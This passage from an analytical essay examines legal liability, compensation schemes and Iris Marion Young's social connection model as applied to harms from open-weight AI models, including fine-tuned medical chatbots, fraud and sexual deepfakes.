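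A defendant who is not an accomplice may still have been careless. Mexico had to prove more than negligence because a federal statute shields gun manufacturers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that AI developers that join a private oversight scheme receive similar protection from tort suits over user misuse. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that those developers took reasonable care unless a claimant proved otherwise.

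### Whether liability deters openness

AI Frontiers argues that uncertain standards of care put open developers at a disadvantage. Legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what reasonable care requires, and existing customs come mostly from closed developers, who can monitor their users and revoke their access. An open developer who can't do either has no clear way to comply. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that the risk is hard to insure. An open developer may also face claims for as long as people use old copies of its model.

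Nobel and colleagues warn that individual developers and small teams can't afford to defend a lawsuit, so a crude liability rule could drive them out and leave the market to large companies.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that special treatment for open developers would revive charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected hospitals and other charities from negligence suits. Someone who gives something away still has to take care, even though the gift may be generous and useful. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes an exemption, and thinks some organisations use talk of democracy and innovation strategically to obtain one.

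Choi and Atkinson have the better argument about immunity. A court can allow for the difference between open and closed developers without exempting either, because reasonable care doesn't require a developer to do the impossible. Open developers are exposed to liability for longer, but this reflects a real difference in risk, since old copies of their models can go on causing harm. AI Frontiers is more persuasive about uncertainty, which discourages careful developers as well as careless ones. It suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a written record of why the developer decided to publish. These requirements would also give courts something definite to compare a developer's conduct with.

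### How far the threat of a suit reaches

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as always applying unless a law says otherwise. The software firm's duty to test its model therefore exists before any patient is hurt, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to test now. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that governments can make such duties more precise without passing a law, because courts may consult official guidance when they decide what was reasonable.

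Some duties may continue after release. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of the law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under it, a person whose conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce that risk, even if the conduct was blameless. A laboratory that learned its model was giving less cautious answers about medicines might have to publish a warning and a corrected version. This duty comes close to the forward-looking responsibility that van de Poel and Sand describe, although it would not cover a risk of purely financial loss.

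The threat of a lawsuit works best against defendants whom claimants can find and who can pay. An anonymous hobbyist with no savings has little reason to fear a suit, and a volunteer in another country has even less. Ramakrishnan lists early American suits against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, which all run their own chatbots. In one, a mother blamed Character.AI for her son's suicide. A Florida judge let much of the case proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026. A company that runs a chatbot usually has a record of what it told the user. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the only record may be on that person's computer.

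Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. If the laboratory tests how its model behaves after fine-tuning and finds that the caution disappears, the report could help prevent the patient's injury, but her lawyer could also use it to prove the laboratory knew of the danger. Nobel and colleagues think this gives developers a reason to keep safety evaluations and similar records private. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the available liability rules, but thinks this incentive is so perverse that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks.

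## Liability without fault and shared compensation

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm whether or not it was careless. A laboratory would therefore save no money by leaving its model untested, and might save money by finding a fault early.

### Why the law sometimes ignores fault

In 1944 California's highest court ruled for a waitress injured by an exploding bottle of Coca-Cola. She couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong, but the court inferred carelessness from the explosion. One judge, Roger Traynor, thought the bottler should pay whether or not it had been careless. He reasoned that it could do more than she could to prevent exploding bottles, and that it could insure itself and add the cost to the price of its drinks, whereas an injury might ruin the person who suffered it. California adopted his view for defective products in 1963, and most American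 states followed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, rests on similar reasoning. Its preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern production fairly. (The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a moral counterpart, for harms that nobody intended.)

Traynor's argument works less well for free products. A laboratory that publishes its weights for free has no price to raise, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a model would save its users $5 million a year, cause $1 million of injuries and earn the laboratory nothing. Society would be $4 million better off, but a laboratory that had to pay for every injury would lose $1 million by publishing the model. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for much the same reason. Strict liability is a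 better fit for a firm that sells a product built on the model, because that firm can spread the cost among its customers and chose which model to use.

### What the EU Directive covers

The Directive replaces a 1985 law under which, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new rules treat software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. American law is less settled. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that most courts have looked at individual design features, though at least one, in the Character.AI case, treated a whole chatbot as a product.

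A claimant under the Directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings don't excuse an otherwise unsafe product, so a line under the chat window telling patients to consult a doctor would not be enough.

Several rules make proof easier for the claimant. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

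The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Purely financial loss and invasion of privacy are not enough by themselves to support a claim. The Directive therefore helps the victim in the original fraud case little more than negligence law does, unless the fraud caused her psychological harm that a doctor would certify.

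If the fraudster also robs and injures her, the law covers her injuries, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a criminal contributed to the harm. But she would still have to show that the product was defective. The preamble gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security vulnerability in a product. A chat program that writes persuasive love letters for a robber has no such vulnerability, and a court might well decide that it is not defective.

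A second proposal might have helped some of the people this Directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. Socialists and Greens supported them, while the centre-right said the EU already had enough regulation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Socialists, discusses with Jahangir the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of companies.

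### Free models and the firms that build on them

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial. The hobbyist and the volunteer in the fraud case are probably not liable under the Directive, because they publish their files for free and sell nothing.

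It is less certain that an open-weight model counts as open-source software. The Directive describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and redistribute. It doesn't expressly mention published weights, although another EU definition does, according to a European Commission page that compares several. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and process, and some licences restrict what people may do with the model. A court could read the exclusion for open-source software generously, because legislators wanted to protect research, or decide that open-weight models don't qualify.

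Supply can be commercial even when the product is free. The Directive covers products that a business gives away in the course of its trade, and software that people get in exchange for personal data. A laboratory that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service therefore appears to be supplying them commercially.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, draws a similar line, and the European Commission applies it to free software only when the software is supplied commercially. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance counts as commercial both paid enterprise editions and services that make money through the software. The guidance doesn't bind courts in liability cases. Januschewsky, who is about to launch an app, thinks a free tool on a company's own website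 probably falls outside the exclusion, but isn't quite sure.

A firm that builds non-commercial free software into a product and sells it is liable for defects in that software, but the person who wrote the software is not. The chat firm in the fraud case would therefore be liable for defects in the hobbyist's model as if it had made the model itself.

An injured person then doesn't have to find the hobbyist or work out who did what to the weights. The rule also gives the firm a reason to test a free model before choosing it, because the firm would have to pay for the model's defects. Builders who now pick whatever is easiest to install might become more selective.

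### Fine-tuning as manufacture

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect.

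These rules suit a refurbished washing machine better than a model. If a repairer replaces the motor and the door lock fails, the lock is clearly a separate part. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. The software firm in the clinic case removed the model's caution while trying to change its tone, and it would struggle to identify a part it had not changed.

The condition about foresight is also awkward, because if a laboratory writes in its risk assessment that people will fine-tune its model for medical use, those people are less likely to count as substantial modifiers. This matters less for a firm that sells the fine-tuned model under its own name, since it counts as a manufacturer anyway.

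A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appeared after it placed the product on the market. It is liable if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and the Directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to a modification by someone else. An open licence permits anyone to modify the model, so a literal reading might make the laboratory liable for defects that thousands of strangers introduce. On that reading, the strangers would not be modifying the model "outside the manufacturer's control".

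Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that result. The preamble says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a general licence. But that passage is about adding components, and a licence is more than a technical possibility. Until a court decides whether a general licence counts as consent, a careful laboratory has to allow for either answer.

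### The patient's claim

Suppose the clinic is in Germany and all the software reached the market after the new rules took effect. The software firm counts as a manufacturer because it developed and sold the tuned model. The patient has to show that an assistant that approves a dangerous combination of medicines is less safe than the public may expect, which should not be difficult. She no longer has to show that the firm should have spent an afternoon on tests. A court would probably presume that the defect caused her internal bleeding, because bleeding is a typical result of that combination.

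The firm's best defence may be that a wrong answer is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a health column mistakenly said hours instead of minutes. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because the firm designed it to respond to each patient, and the fault lies in how the program behaves. Under the Directive's preamble, manufacturers are also liable for products they design to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The patient has the better argument, but it is untested.

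Two other defences look weaker. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have known about this kind of defect since 2023. A court can also reduce the patient's compensation if she was careless. The firm could argue that she should have read the leaflet in the painkiller's box, but asking her clinic was reasonable.

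The clinic may also be liable, particularly if it put its own name on the assistant. It would probably reply that it provides a medical service, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. The laboratory would say that its model was cautious when released. The patient could respond that the model was defective from the start if ordinary fine-tuning could remove its caution, or she could rely on the open licence.

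The platform is liable only as a last resort, if at all. A distributor becomes liable only if the claimant can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The rule applies to an online marketplace only if an ordinary consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the product.

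If the software firm were outside the EU, it would still be liable, and so would its importer and any authorised representative in the EU. This works well for goods shipped with import paperwork, such as washing machines. But if a clinic downloads a model directly from a foreign website, the clinic may be the only importer.

### When and where the new rules apply

EU countries have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, because a correction moved the date by one day, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. (The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* has the earlier wording, "after 9 December 2026".)

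Older products stay under the 1985 law, so the new rules do not cover the original version of any open-weight model already on the EU market, including gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. If a firm later substantially modifies one of these models and sells the result, the modified model is a new product and the new rules apply to it.

A directive doesn't bind private firms until a national law puts it into effect, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote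 for 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the law passed that day. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December.

The national laws will differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects and that Denmark's would make distributors pay unless they can show they were not at fault. If a Danish court treated a model platform as a distributor, the platform would have to defend the way it checks uploads.

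### Collecting the whole loss from one defendant

Where several parties are liable under the Directive, the patient can collect her entire loss from any of them, a rule called joint and several liability. Suppose she has lost $100,000, and a court would assign 70% of the responsibility to the software firm and 30% to the clinic. She can collect the full amount from the clinic, which can then try to recover $70,000 from the firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the clinic bears that loss. If each party owed only its own share, the firm's bankruptcy would leave the patient with $30,000.

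Joint and several liability works well against the problem of many hands as long as one liable party can pay. If a defendant is bankrupt, the other liable businesses bear its share, and they at least chose to deal with each other. The rule can be harsh on a party that played a small part, and it encourages claimants to sue the richest defendant, which will often be the laboratory.

No contract or licence can limit what the patient may claim. But a firm that uses a small software maker's product can agree not to seek reimbursement from the maker. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left out the rule allowing this, in Germany's case because contract law already dealt with it.

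The defendants still have to settle how much of the compensation each will pay. Hilbert suggests basing the shares on how specific each party's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. That would put most of the patient's loss on the software firm, which chose both the medical purpose and the training examples. Hilbert accepts that existing law still has a gap in how to divide liability when many people build one system. The approach also depends on tracing each decision to an identifiable person, which is more realistic for a company's own chatbot than for a model that has passed through anonymous accounts.

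### Dividing a loss by market share

Joint liability doesn't help a claimant who can't tell which company's product hurt her. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that a woman who could not identify which company had made the pills that allegedly harmed her could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. The companies had all used the same formula, so over many lawsuits each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

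In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that a company with 10% of national DES sales did not have a substantial share of the market. In another DES case a few years later, the court ruled that each company owed only its own share of the loss, so victims bore the share of any maker that had closed.

Suppose a legislature applied this idea to open-weight models and allowed claims for financial loss. Fraudsters using modified models take $1 million from their victims. Investigators know that all the models descend from three developers' work, but they can't tell which model was used in which fraud. The developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads. The last two columns show what each developer's models actually contributed, which nobody in the lawsuit knows.

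| Developer | Share of downloads | Pays | Share of the fraud | Loss from its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| B | 30% | $300,000 | 20% | $200,000 |
| C | 20% | $200,000 | 70% | $700,000 |

Fraudsters prefer C's model because its refusals are easy to remove. A pays $400,000 too much and C pays $500,000 too little. This split also gives C too little incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose C could halve the fraud committed with its model by spending $100,000. The total loss would fall by $350,000, but C pays only a fifth of any loss, so its own bill would fall by $70,000, which is $30,000 less than it spent.

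The shares also depend on whether downloads by automated software tests are counted. If such tests made up half of A's downloads and none of the others', excluding them would cut A's share to a third and its bill to about $333,000, and would raise B's bill to $400,000 for the same frauds.

These errors arise because models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable. They differ in ability and in how firmly they refuse, and modifiers change them further. Dividing the loss among the base models' developers leaves out the modifiers. Counting downloads of derivatives could include them, but many modifiers are unpaid individuals who could not pay a share of $1 million.

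In another DES case, decided in 1989, New York's highest court based each maker's share on the risk it had created for the public as a whole. A legislature could similarly give more weight to models whose safeguards are easy to remove. That would shift some of the cost from A to C, but ranking models reliably enough to divide costs would require much better tests than exist now.

Victims may then be unable to collect from some of the developers. Suppose C is a group of volunteers with no money, and B is a company abroad with no assets that a local court can seize. If each developer owes only its own share, the victims receive A's $500,000 and lose the rest. If liability is joint, A pays the full $1 million, ten times the loss from its own models.

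When investigators can identify the model, an ordinary claim against the people who supplied it is better than any of these approaches, including market-share liability.

### Compulsory insurance

Most countries make drivers carry insurance so that the people they injure get paid. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to insure, although the Commission must consider whether insurance is available when it reviews the law. A German trade notice, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new rules may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

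A law could require any business that offers an AI application to the public to carry liability insurance. That would include the chat firm and the clinic, which authorities can find. The insurer would have to pay for the patient's bleeding, so it would want to know what the clinic and its supplier had tested. It could charge less if the testing was good, which could encourage better testing and prevent some harm.

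However, insurers need to estimate how often such injuries happen before they can set a price, and there is hardly any data. They might charge very high premiums or refuse to cover AI at all, and a duty to insure would then effectively ban small firms. Extending the duty to modifiers would be worse, because nobody could check the insurance of more than a thousand accounts, many of them anonymous, and most hobbyists would either ignore the rule or stop publishing.

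### Funds and levies

A fund can pay victims when nobody liable can be found or made to pay. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does this for people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, and insured drivers bear the cost through their premiums. Hilbert suggests vaccine compensation as a precedent. Since the late 1980s, an American programme funded by a small tax on each dose has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault.

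The Directive lets EU countries set up funds for victims of defective products who can't get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable parties are insolvent. The European Parliament and Council preferred private funding but left the choice to each country.

A fund could also help people harmed by many strangers. In 2014 the US Supreme Court considered how much a man owed a victim of child abuse for possessing two images of it. Thousands of other people also possessed images of her, but she asked him for her whole loss, about $3.4 million. The Court rejected both that amount and an award of nothing, but gave judges no formula for setting the amount. Congress later created a fund, financed by convicted offenders, from which such victims could claim a single payment of $35,000. A similar fund could pay for therapy for a woman in Olivia's position, without requiring her to trace everyone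 who had trained or downloaded an adapter based on photographs of her abuse.

For open-weight models, the levy would have to fall on someone who earns money. If commercial AI applications in a country take in $2 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise the $1 million that the fraud victims lost. Deciding who could claim would be harder. If the fund paid only for frauds that involved a model, victims would have to prove that a model wrote the messages, and someone who had lost the same amount to a handwritten letter would get nothing. A general fund for fraud victims seems fairer, but there would be less reason to charge only AI firms for it.

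*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compensating people for a harm from stopping, correcting and preventing it. If a fund only pays claims, the patient gets her $100,000 in compensation, but the chatbot may still be giving other people the same answer.

A flat levy does not change that, because a chat firm with revenue of $400,000 would pay $200 whether or not it screened its customers. The fund would do more if it raised the levy for firms with a bad record, or paid victims at once and then sought repayment from any liable firm. The Directive allows the second approach where national law lets someone who compensates a victim take over her claim. Neither method works against an anonymous modifier, and both work only if firms can still be sued. If legislators gave firms immunity in return for paying the levy, careless firms would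 have less to fear than they do now.

The fund's records might prevent more harm than its charges do. At present, probably nobody would connect the patient's bleeding with a change to a model. A claim to the fund would name the application and, if the clinic had to disclose it, the model. If three clinics reported bleeding after advice from the same tuned model, the fund could warn every other clinic that used it. Separate lawsuits, many of which end in confidential settlements, are much less likely to reveal the pattern.

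## The social connection model

A compensation fund can pay a victim when nobody deserves blame, but it doesn't oblige anyone to change the conditions that led to the harm. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust social process shares a duty to help change it, even if they have done nothing wrong. She calls this the social connection model and applies it to the clothing trade in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005). Harms from open-weight models vary widely in how closely they resemble that example.

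### The clothing trade

Young's example is the sweatshop. Most of the workers are women, often as young as 13 or 14, who sew for 10 to 16 hours a day in the busy season. Many earn less than the legal minimum wage, and employers threaten or sack people who try to form a union. The shops that sell the clothes seldom own the factories. Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines from an American importer, which sent its specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, who spread the work over many small factories, which passed some of it on to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

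In this chain, a factory owner who breaks labour law deserves punishment, and officials who ignore the violation deserve blame. But an owner on the edge of bankruptcy can say with some truth that a competitor would take his orders if he raised wages. The exporter is under pressure from the retailer, and a poor country that enforces strict standards may lose its factories to a neighbour. These excuses resemble the laboratory's argument that someone else would have released a similar model anyway.

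Young calls the result structural injustice. It exists when many people's actions, working through institutions, put large categories of people under "a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their abilities. The same process gives other people power over them or plentiful resources. Most participants are pursuing their own aims within accepted rules. Every social structure limits what people can do, and the injustice is that these limits unfairly burden some people and benefit others.

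Her later book, unfinished when she died in 2006, uses a more familiar example. The review of *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because her landlord has sold the building to a developer. She can't find anywhere affordable near her job. Himmelreich and Lim add in *AI and Structural Injustice* that Sandy spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and then can't pay the three months' rent that the new landlord wants in advance. Everyone she deals with may have treated her decently.

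For Young, Sandy's trouble is structural because many other people in her position face the same threat, whoever their landlords are. A harm does not count as structural just because nobody is to blame for it.

### Five differences from liability

Liability, as Young describes it, means tracing a harm to particular people and holding them responsible, which implies that no one else is responsible. Her own model does not isolate culprits. Hired thugs who beat factory workers are guilty of a crime, but convicting them doesn't settle what the retailer and its customers should do about the factories. In the fraud case, after the fraudster goes to prison, the hobbyist, the volunteer and the platform still have to decide what to do about the next one.

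Liability also treats a harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable state, which compensation is meant to restore. Under Young's model, people judge the background conditions themselves. It is normal for clothing brands to put more money and attention into advertising than into the workers who make the clothes, and she thinks people should question that. Among people who share models, it is normal to publish a derivative with an automatically written model card, and to build on whichever model is easiest to install. Neither practice breaks a rule, but both make it harder for a clinic to find out what it is using.

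Young's model is more about the future than the past, although she accepts that each model covers both. Unlike a robbery, which is over by the time anyone goes to court, sweatshops continue. She notes that campaigners rarely ask for a factory to close, because two more are likely to open somewhere else. Deleting a popular AI model has a similar weakness, since other people have usually copied it.

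Responsibility under the model is shared. Each person is personally responsible for a part, but nobody can work out the size of that part by separating one person's contribution from everyone else's. Market-share liability requires that calculation. Young thinks there is no point in attempting it for an ongoing process that involves millions of people.

Finally, people can meet this responsibility only through collective action. A shopper who quietly stops buying sweatshop clothes will not change working conditions, and a modifier who does the same with uploading will probably not change what fraudsters can download. Young wants people to persuade others that the situation is unjust, organise, and press those who can change the rules, often, though not always, by working through governments.

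Young says that the people who suffer an injustice share this responsibility, though she doesn't mean that they are to blame. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know things that outsiders don't, and employers' inspection schemes often fail when they leave workers out. But workers may be unable to act without support from people with more power, as Young acknowledges. Similarly, a girl whose classmates have made a sexual deepfake of her could know things that would help a school or a platform design a better response, but it would be wrong to make that response depend on her campaigning for it.

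Young says she does not want to "replace or reject" liability, which she considers indispensable to any legal system. The patient can still sue the software firm, and the police should still pursue the fraudster. The social connection model adds duties for people whom a court would rightly not hold liable.

### Which open-weight harms fit

The two invented cases fit Young's definition badly. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, gives a street robbery and a defective drug as examples of injustices that people cause directly. A single romance fraud is much like the robbery, and the patient's bleeding much like an injury from the drug. The clinic case may have no wrongdoer, but that alone does not make it a structural injustice.

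Either harm could become structural if it persistently affected a particular group. Fraudsters might use cheap models to target lonely old people so often that they could no longer safely answer the phone or meet anyone online. Clinics in poor areas might replace nurses with badly tuned chatbots while richer patients still saw nurses. There is no good evidence yet that open-weight models have caused either situation.

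A rare catastrophe also fits Young's definition of structural injustice poorly. The definition describes a continuing pattern in which some people are worse placed and others gain. An engineered pandemic would threaten nearly everyone, although it would probably kill more people in countries with weak health systems. A laboratory that could prevent a pandemic has an excellent reason to do so because so many people would die, even if the laboratory is not part of any such pattern.

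Sexual deepfakes fit the social connection model much better. Nearly all the AI models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues identified by hand depicted women, and girls appear in almost all the synthetic abuse images for which the Internet Watch Foundation recorded a sex. Deepfakes also affect women and girls who never appear in one. A teacher may keep her face off the internet because she knows any pupil with her photograph could make a deepfake, and a girl may drop out of the school play because people will film it. Men and boys face this threat much less often. The same models give their users an easy way to humiliate or blackmail someone.

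Many of the people who make this possible are following accepted rules. A developer releases a better image model, a programmer makes it cheaper to adapt, and a platform hosts the result. Contempt for women is much older than AI. Himmelreich and Lim argue that even a well-intended AI system can worsen an injustice when people use it in a society that is already unjust. That seems to be what general image models have done here.

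However, many of the people who make the images are committing crimes, and philosophers disagree about whether traceable crimes can count as structural injustice. Browne (2024), in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, reserves the term for harms that nobody can meaningfully trace to particular people. On this view, human trafficking is a matter of liability, even though poverty helps cause it. Browne disagrees with Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, who list trafficking and police misconduct among familiar examples of structural injustice.

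Catherine Lu's chapter in the same 2024 collection suggests a way to keep both. Lu treats the murders Gilbert Paul Jordan committed as individual wrongs, and the lasting vulnerability of Indigenous women to violence as a structural injustice. Jordan targeted mostly Indigenous women in a poor part of Vancouver, offering them money to drink until they died of alcohol poisoning. A court convicted him of manslaughter for only one death, and he served six years in prison. In 2017, after he had died, the sister-in-law of another victim, Mary Johns, told a Canadian inquiry that nobody could harm Johns any more, and that she wanted her daughter and granddaughter to be able to walk the streets safely.

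Sexual deepfakes involve both individual wrongdoing and a threat to women and girls as a group. Someone who makes one should answer for it, and so should someone who trains an adapter on photographs of a child's abuse. But the threat to the group would continue even if the police caught every offender they now know about, and Young's model applies to this remaining threat.

### Whether anyone could have prevented it

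Some structural injustices are much easier to prevent than others. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown (2024) thinks Young paid too little attention to this difference because she lacked an adequate account of power. Young presented the shortage of decent housing as an unintended result of many people's ordinary choices. McKeown points out that landlords could charge less and governments have workable remedies. One legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of cases from 2005 to 2008.

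McKeown divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure if nobody intended it or could have foreseen it, and nobody can correct it without changing the whole social structure. It is avoidable if people could foresee it and someone who could remedy it fails to. It is deliberate if powerful people maintain it because they benefit from it. McKeown considers sweatshops deliberate, because multinational clothing companies lobby and set weak standards to keep labour cheap. Climate change is a possible example of the pure type, but McKeown doubts that any real case is pure.

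How an injustice is classified affects who is to blame for it. Young thought that people connected to a structural injustice have a political responsibility that carries no blame. McKeown holds that those who could remedy an injustice and don't, or who deliberately maintain it, are morally responsible for it.

By this test, sexual deepfakes are not a pure injustice. The harm was foreseeable, since Kapoor and colleagues had judged in early 2024 that open models added considerable risk, months before Black Forest Labs released Flux and uploads of celebrity models jumped. It was also at least partly avoidable, because developers, platforms and legislators had some power to reduce it.

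For a few participants, the structural injustice may be deliberate. The owner of a "nudify" app profits directly from how easy it is to undress women in photographs, and would be in the same position as McKeown's clothing companies if he also lobbied against a ban. Most people who modify models are harder to classify. Someone who strips out a model's refusals does so on purpose, but may want uncensored fiction and regret that others use the model for abuse. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown's account does not analyse intention enough. That matters here because it seems wrong to group these modifiers with the app owner merely because they meant to change the model.

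Open weights raise another problem for McKeown's types. A laboratory has a lot of power over its model the day before release and far less the day after. If the test is whether anyone can remedy the injustice now, publishing the weights would move the case closer to the pure type and make the laboratory less accountable. The test should therefore include the power the laboratory had when it chose to publish. The same applies to a platform that waits to act until a model has been widely copied.

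### Whether neglect becomes blameworthy

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, doubted that political responsibility could stay free of blame for long. If someone ought to help change an injustice and doesn't, they have done something wrong once the time for helping has passed. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, raise a related problem. Suppose people who could easily help do nothing for twenty years. If Young excuses the neglect, they had little reason to start helping, but if she holds it against them, her model becomes much more like a liability model.

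Browne defends Young with the example of Rosa, who rents a house near London because she has to commute to work. By renting, Rosa adds very slightly to the demand that prices other people out. She could campaign for affordable housing, but she is connected just as weakly to perhaps thousands of other injustices, and nobody could work on them all. Browne concludes that Rosa has an imperfect responsibility, which means that she may decide which causes to take up and how much to do, and is not at fault for leaving any particular one to others.

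This works well for someone with as little influence as Rosa, but people can still fail to meet an imperfect responsibility. If Rosa never does anything to help anyone, she has failed to meet hers, even though nobody can say which campaign she should have joined. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young allowed for this, since she thought other people could criticise a citizen for doing too little.

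Nussbaum's objection is stronger when a participant has an obvious task. Suppose a platform learns that women keep finding models of themselves on its site, and other platforms invite it to share a list of known files so that they can all block new copies. Joining would take little effort. If the platform ignores the invitation for two years, it can't excuse itself by saying it was busy with thousands of other injustices. It deserves blame for those two years, and Young can accept this without giving up her model, because she never wanted to abolish liability.

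Browne describes how such a change can happen. Fifty years ago, ordinary people could not have known that they were altering the climate. After scientists traced the connection, people could criticise or prohibit some ordinary conduct. Similarly, the software firm's failure to test its model became much closer to ordinary carelessness once researchers had shown that polite training examples can be unsafe.

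*Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (Guljar, 2026) cites research suggesting that guilt and shame often make people defensive, and argues that public pressure from organised groups can move people who feel no guilt. Young made a similar point about executives who become indignant when campaigners blame them. Barry and Macdonald reply that the campaign against sweatshops did well partly because blaming Nike and other large companies gave ordinary shoppers a reason to join.

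Neither side has shown how hobbyists would respond. Some people who modify models object on principle to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and an accusation might well confirm their views. Asking them to describe what a fine-tune changed seems more likely to get an answer.

Guljar also proposes sanctions meant to change a harmful structure rather than to give anyone what they deserve. One example bars executives from their positions if they "knowingly maintained harmful practices". But courts also ask what someone knew when deciding whether they are to blame, so the proposal, though it may be sensible, is closer to liability than Guljar wants.

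### Whether connection is enough

Barry and Macdonald mainly object that Young never explains what it means to contribute to a structural injustice. She turned away from liability partly because nobody can trace which action harmed which worker. But to say who is connected to the harm, we have to know where the harmful process begins and ends, which they think is just as hard to establish.

Barry and Macdonald also think Young's picture of liability is too narrow, because people can be liable for a harm even if nobody's contribution was necessary, as the five asbestos mines might be. They would extend liability to anyone who could reasonably have foreseen a harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. People might also have to find out more about the chains they belong to. When clothing companies said they couldn't see what their subcontractors did, campaigners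 told them to invest in finding out.

This extended liability covers much of the open-weight chain. A platform that hosts celebrity models can foresee that some will be sexual, and a large repackager could read a model's description before converting it. Young's social connection model isn't needed to explain why they should act.

Young's model, however, doesn't require anyone to trace a particular victim's harm to a particular act. An investigator may be unable to find out which adapter made a given image, but can still see that publishing adapters of real women adds to the supply of such images. Barry and Macdonald accept that connecting general types of participant with general types of harm is much easier than matching individuals, and they want liability to rest on the same kind of connection.

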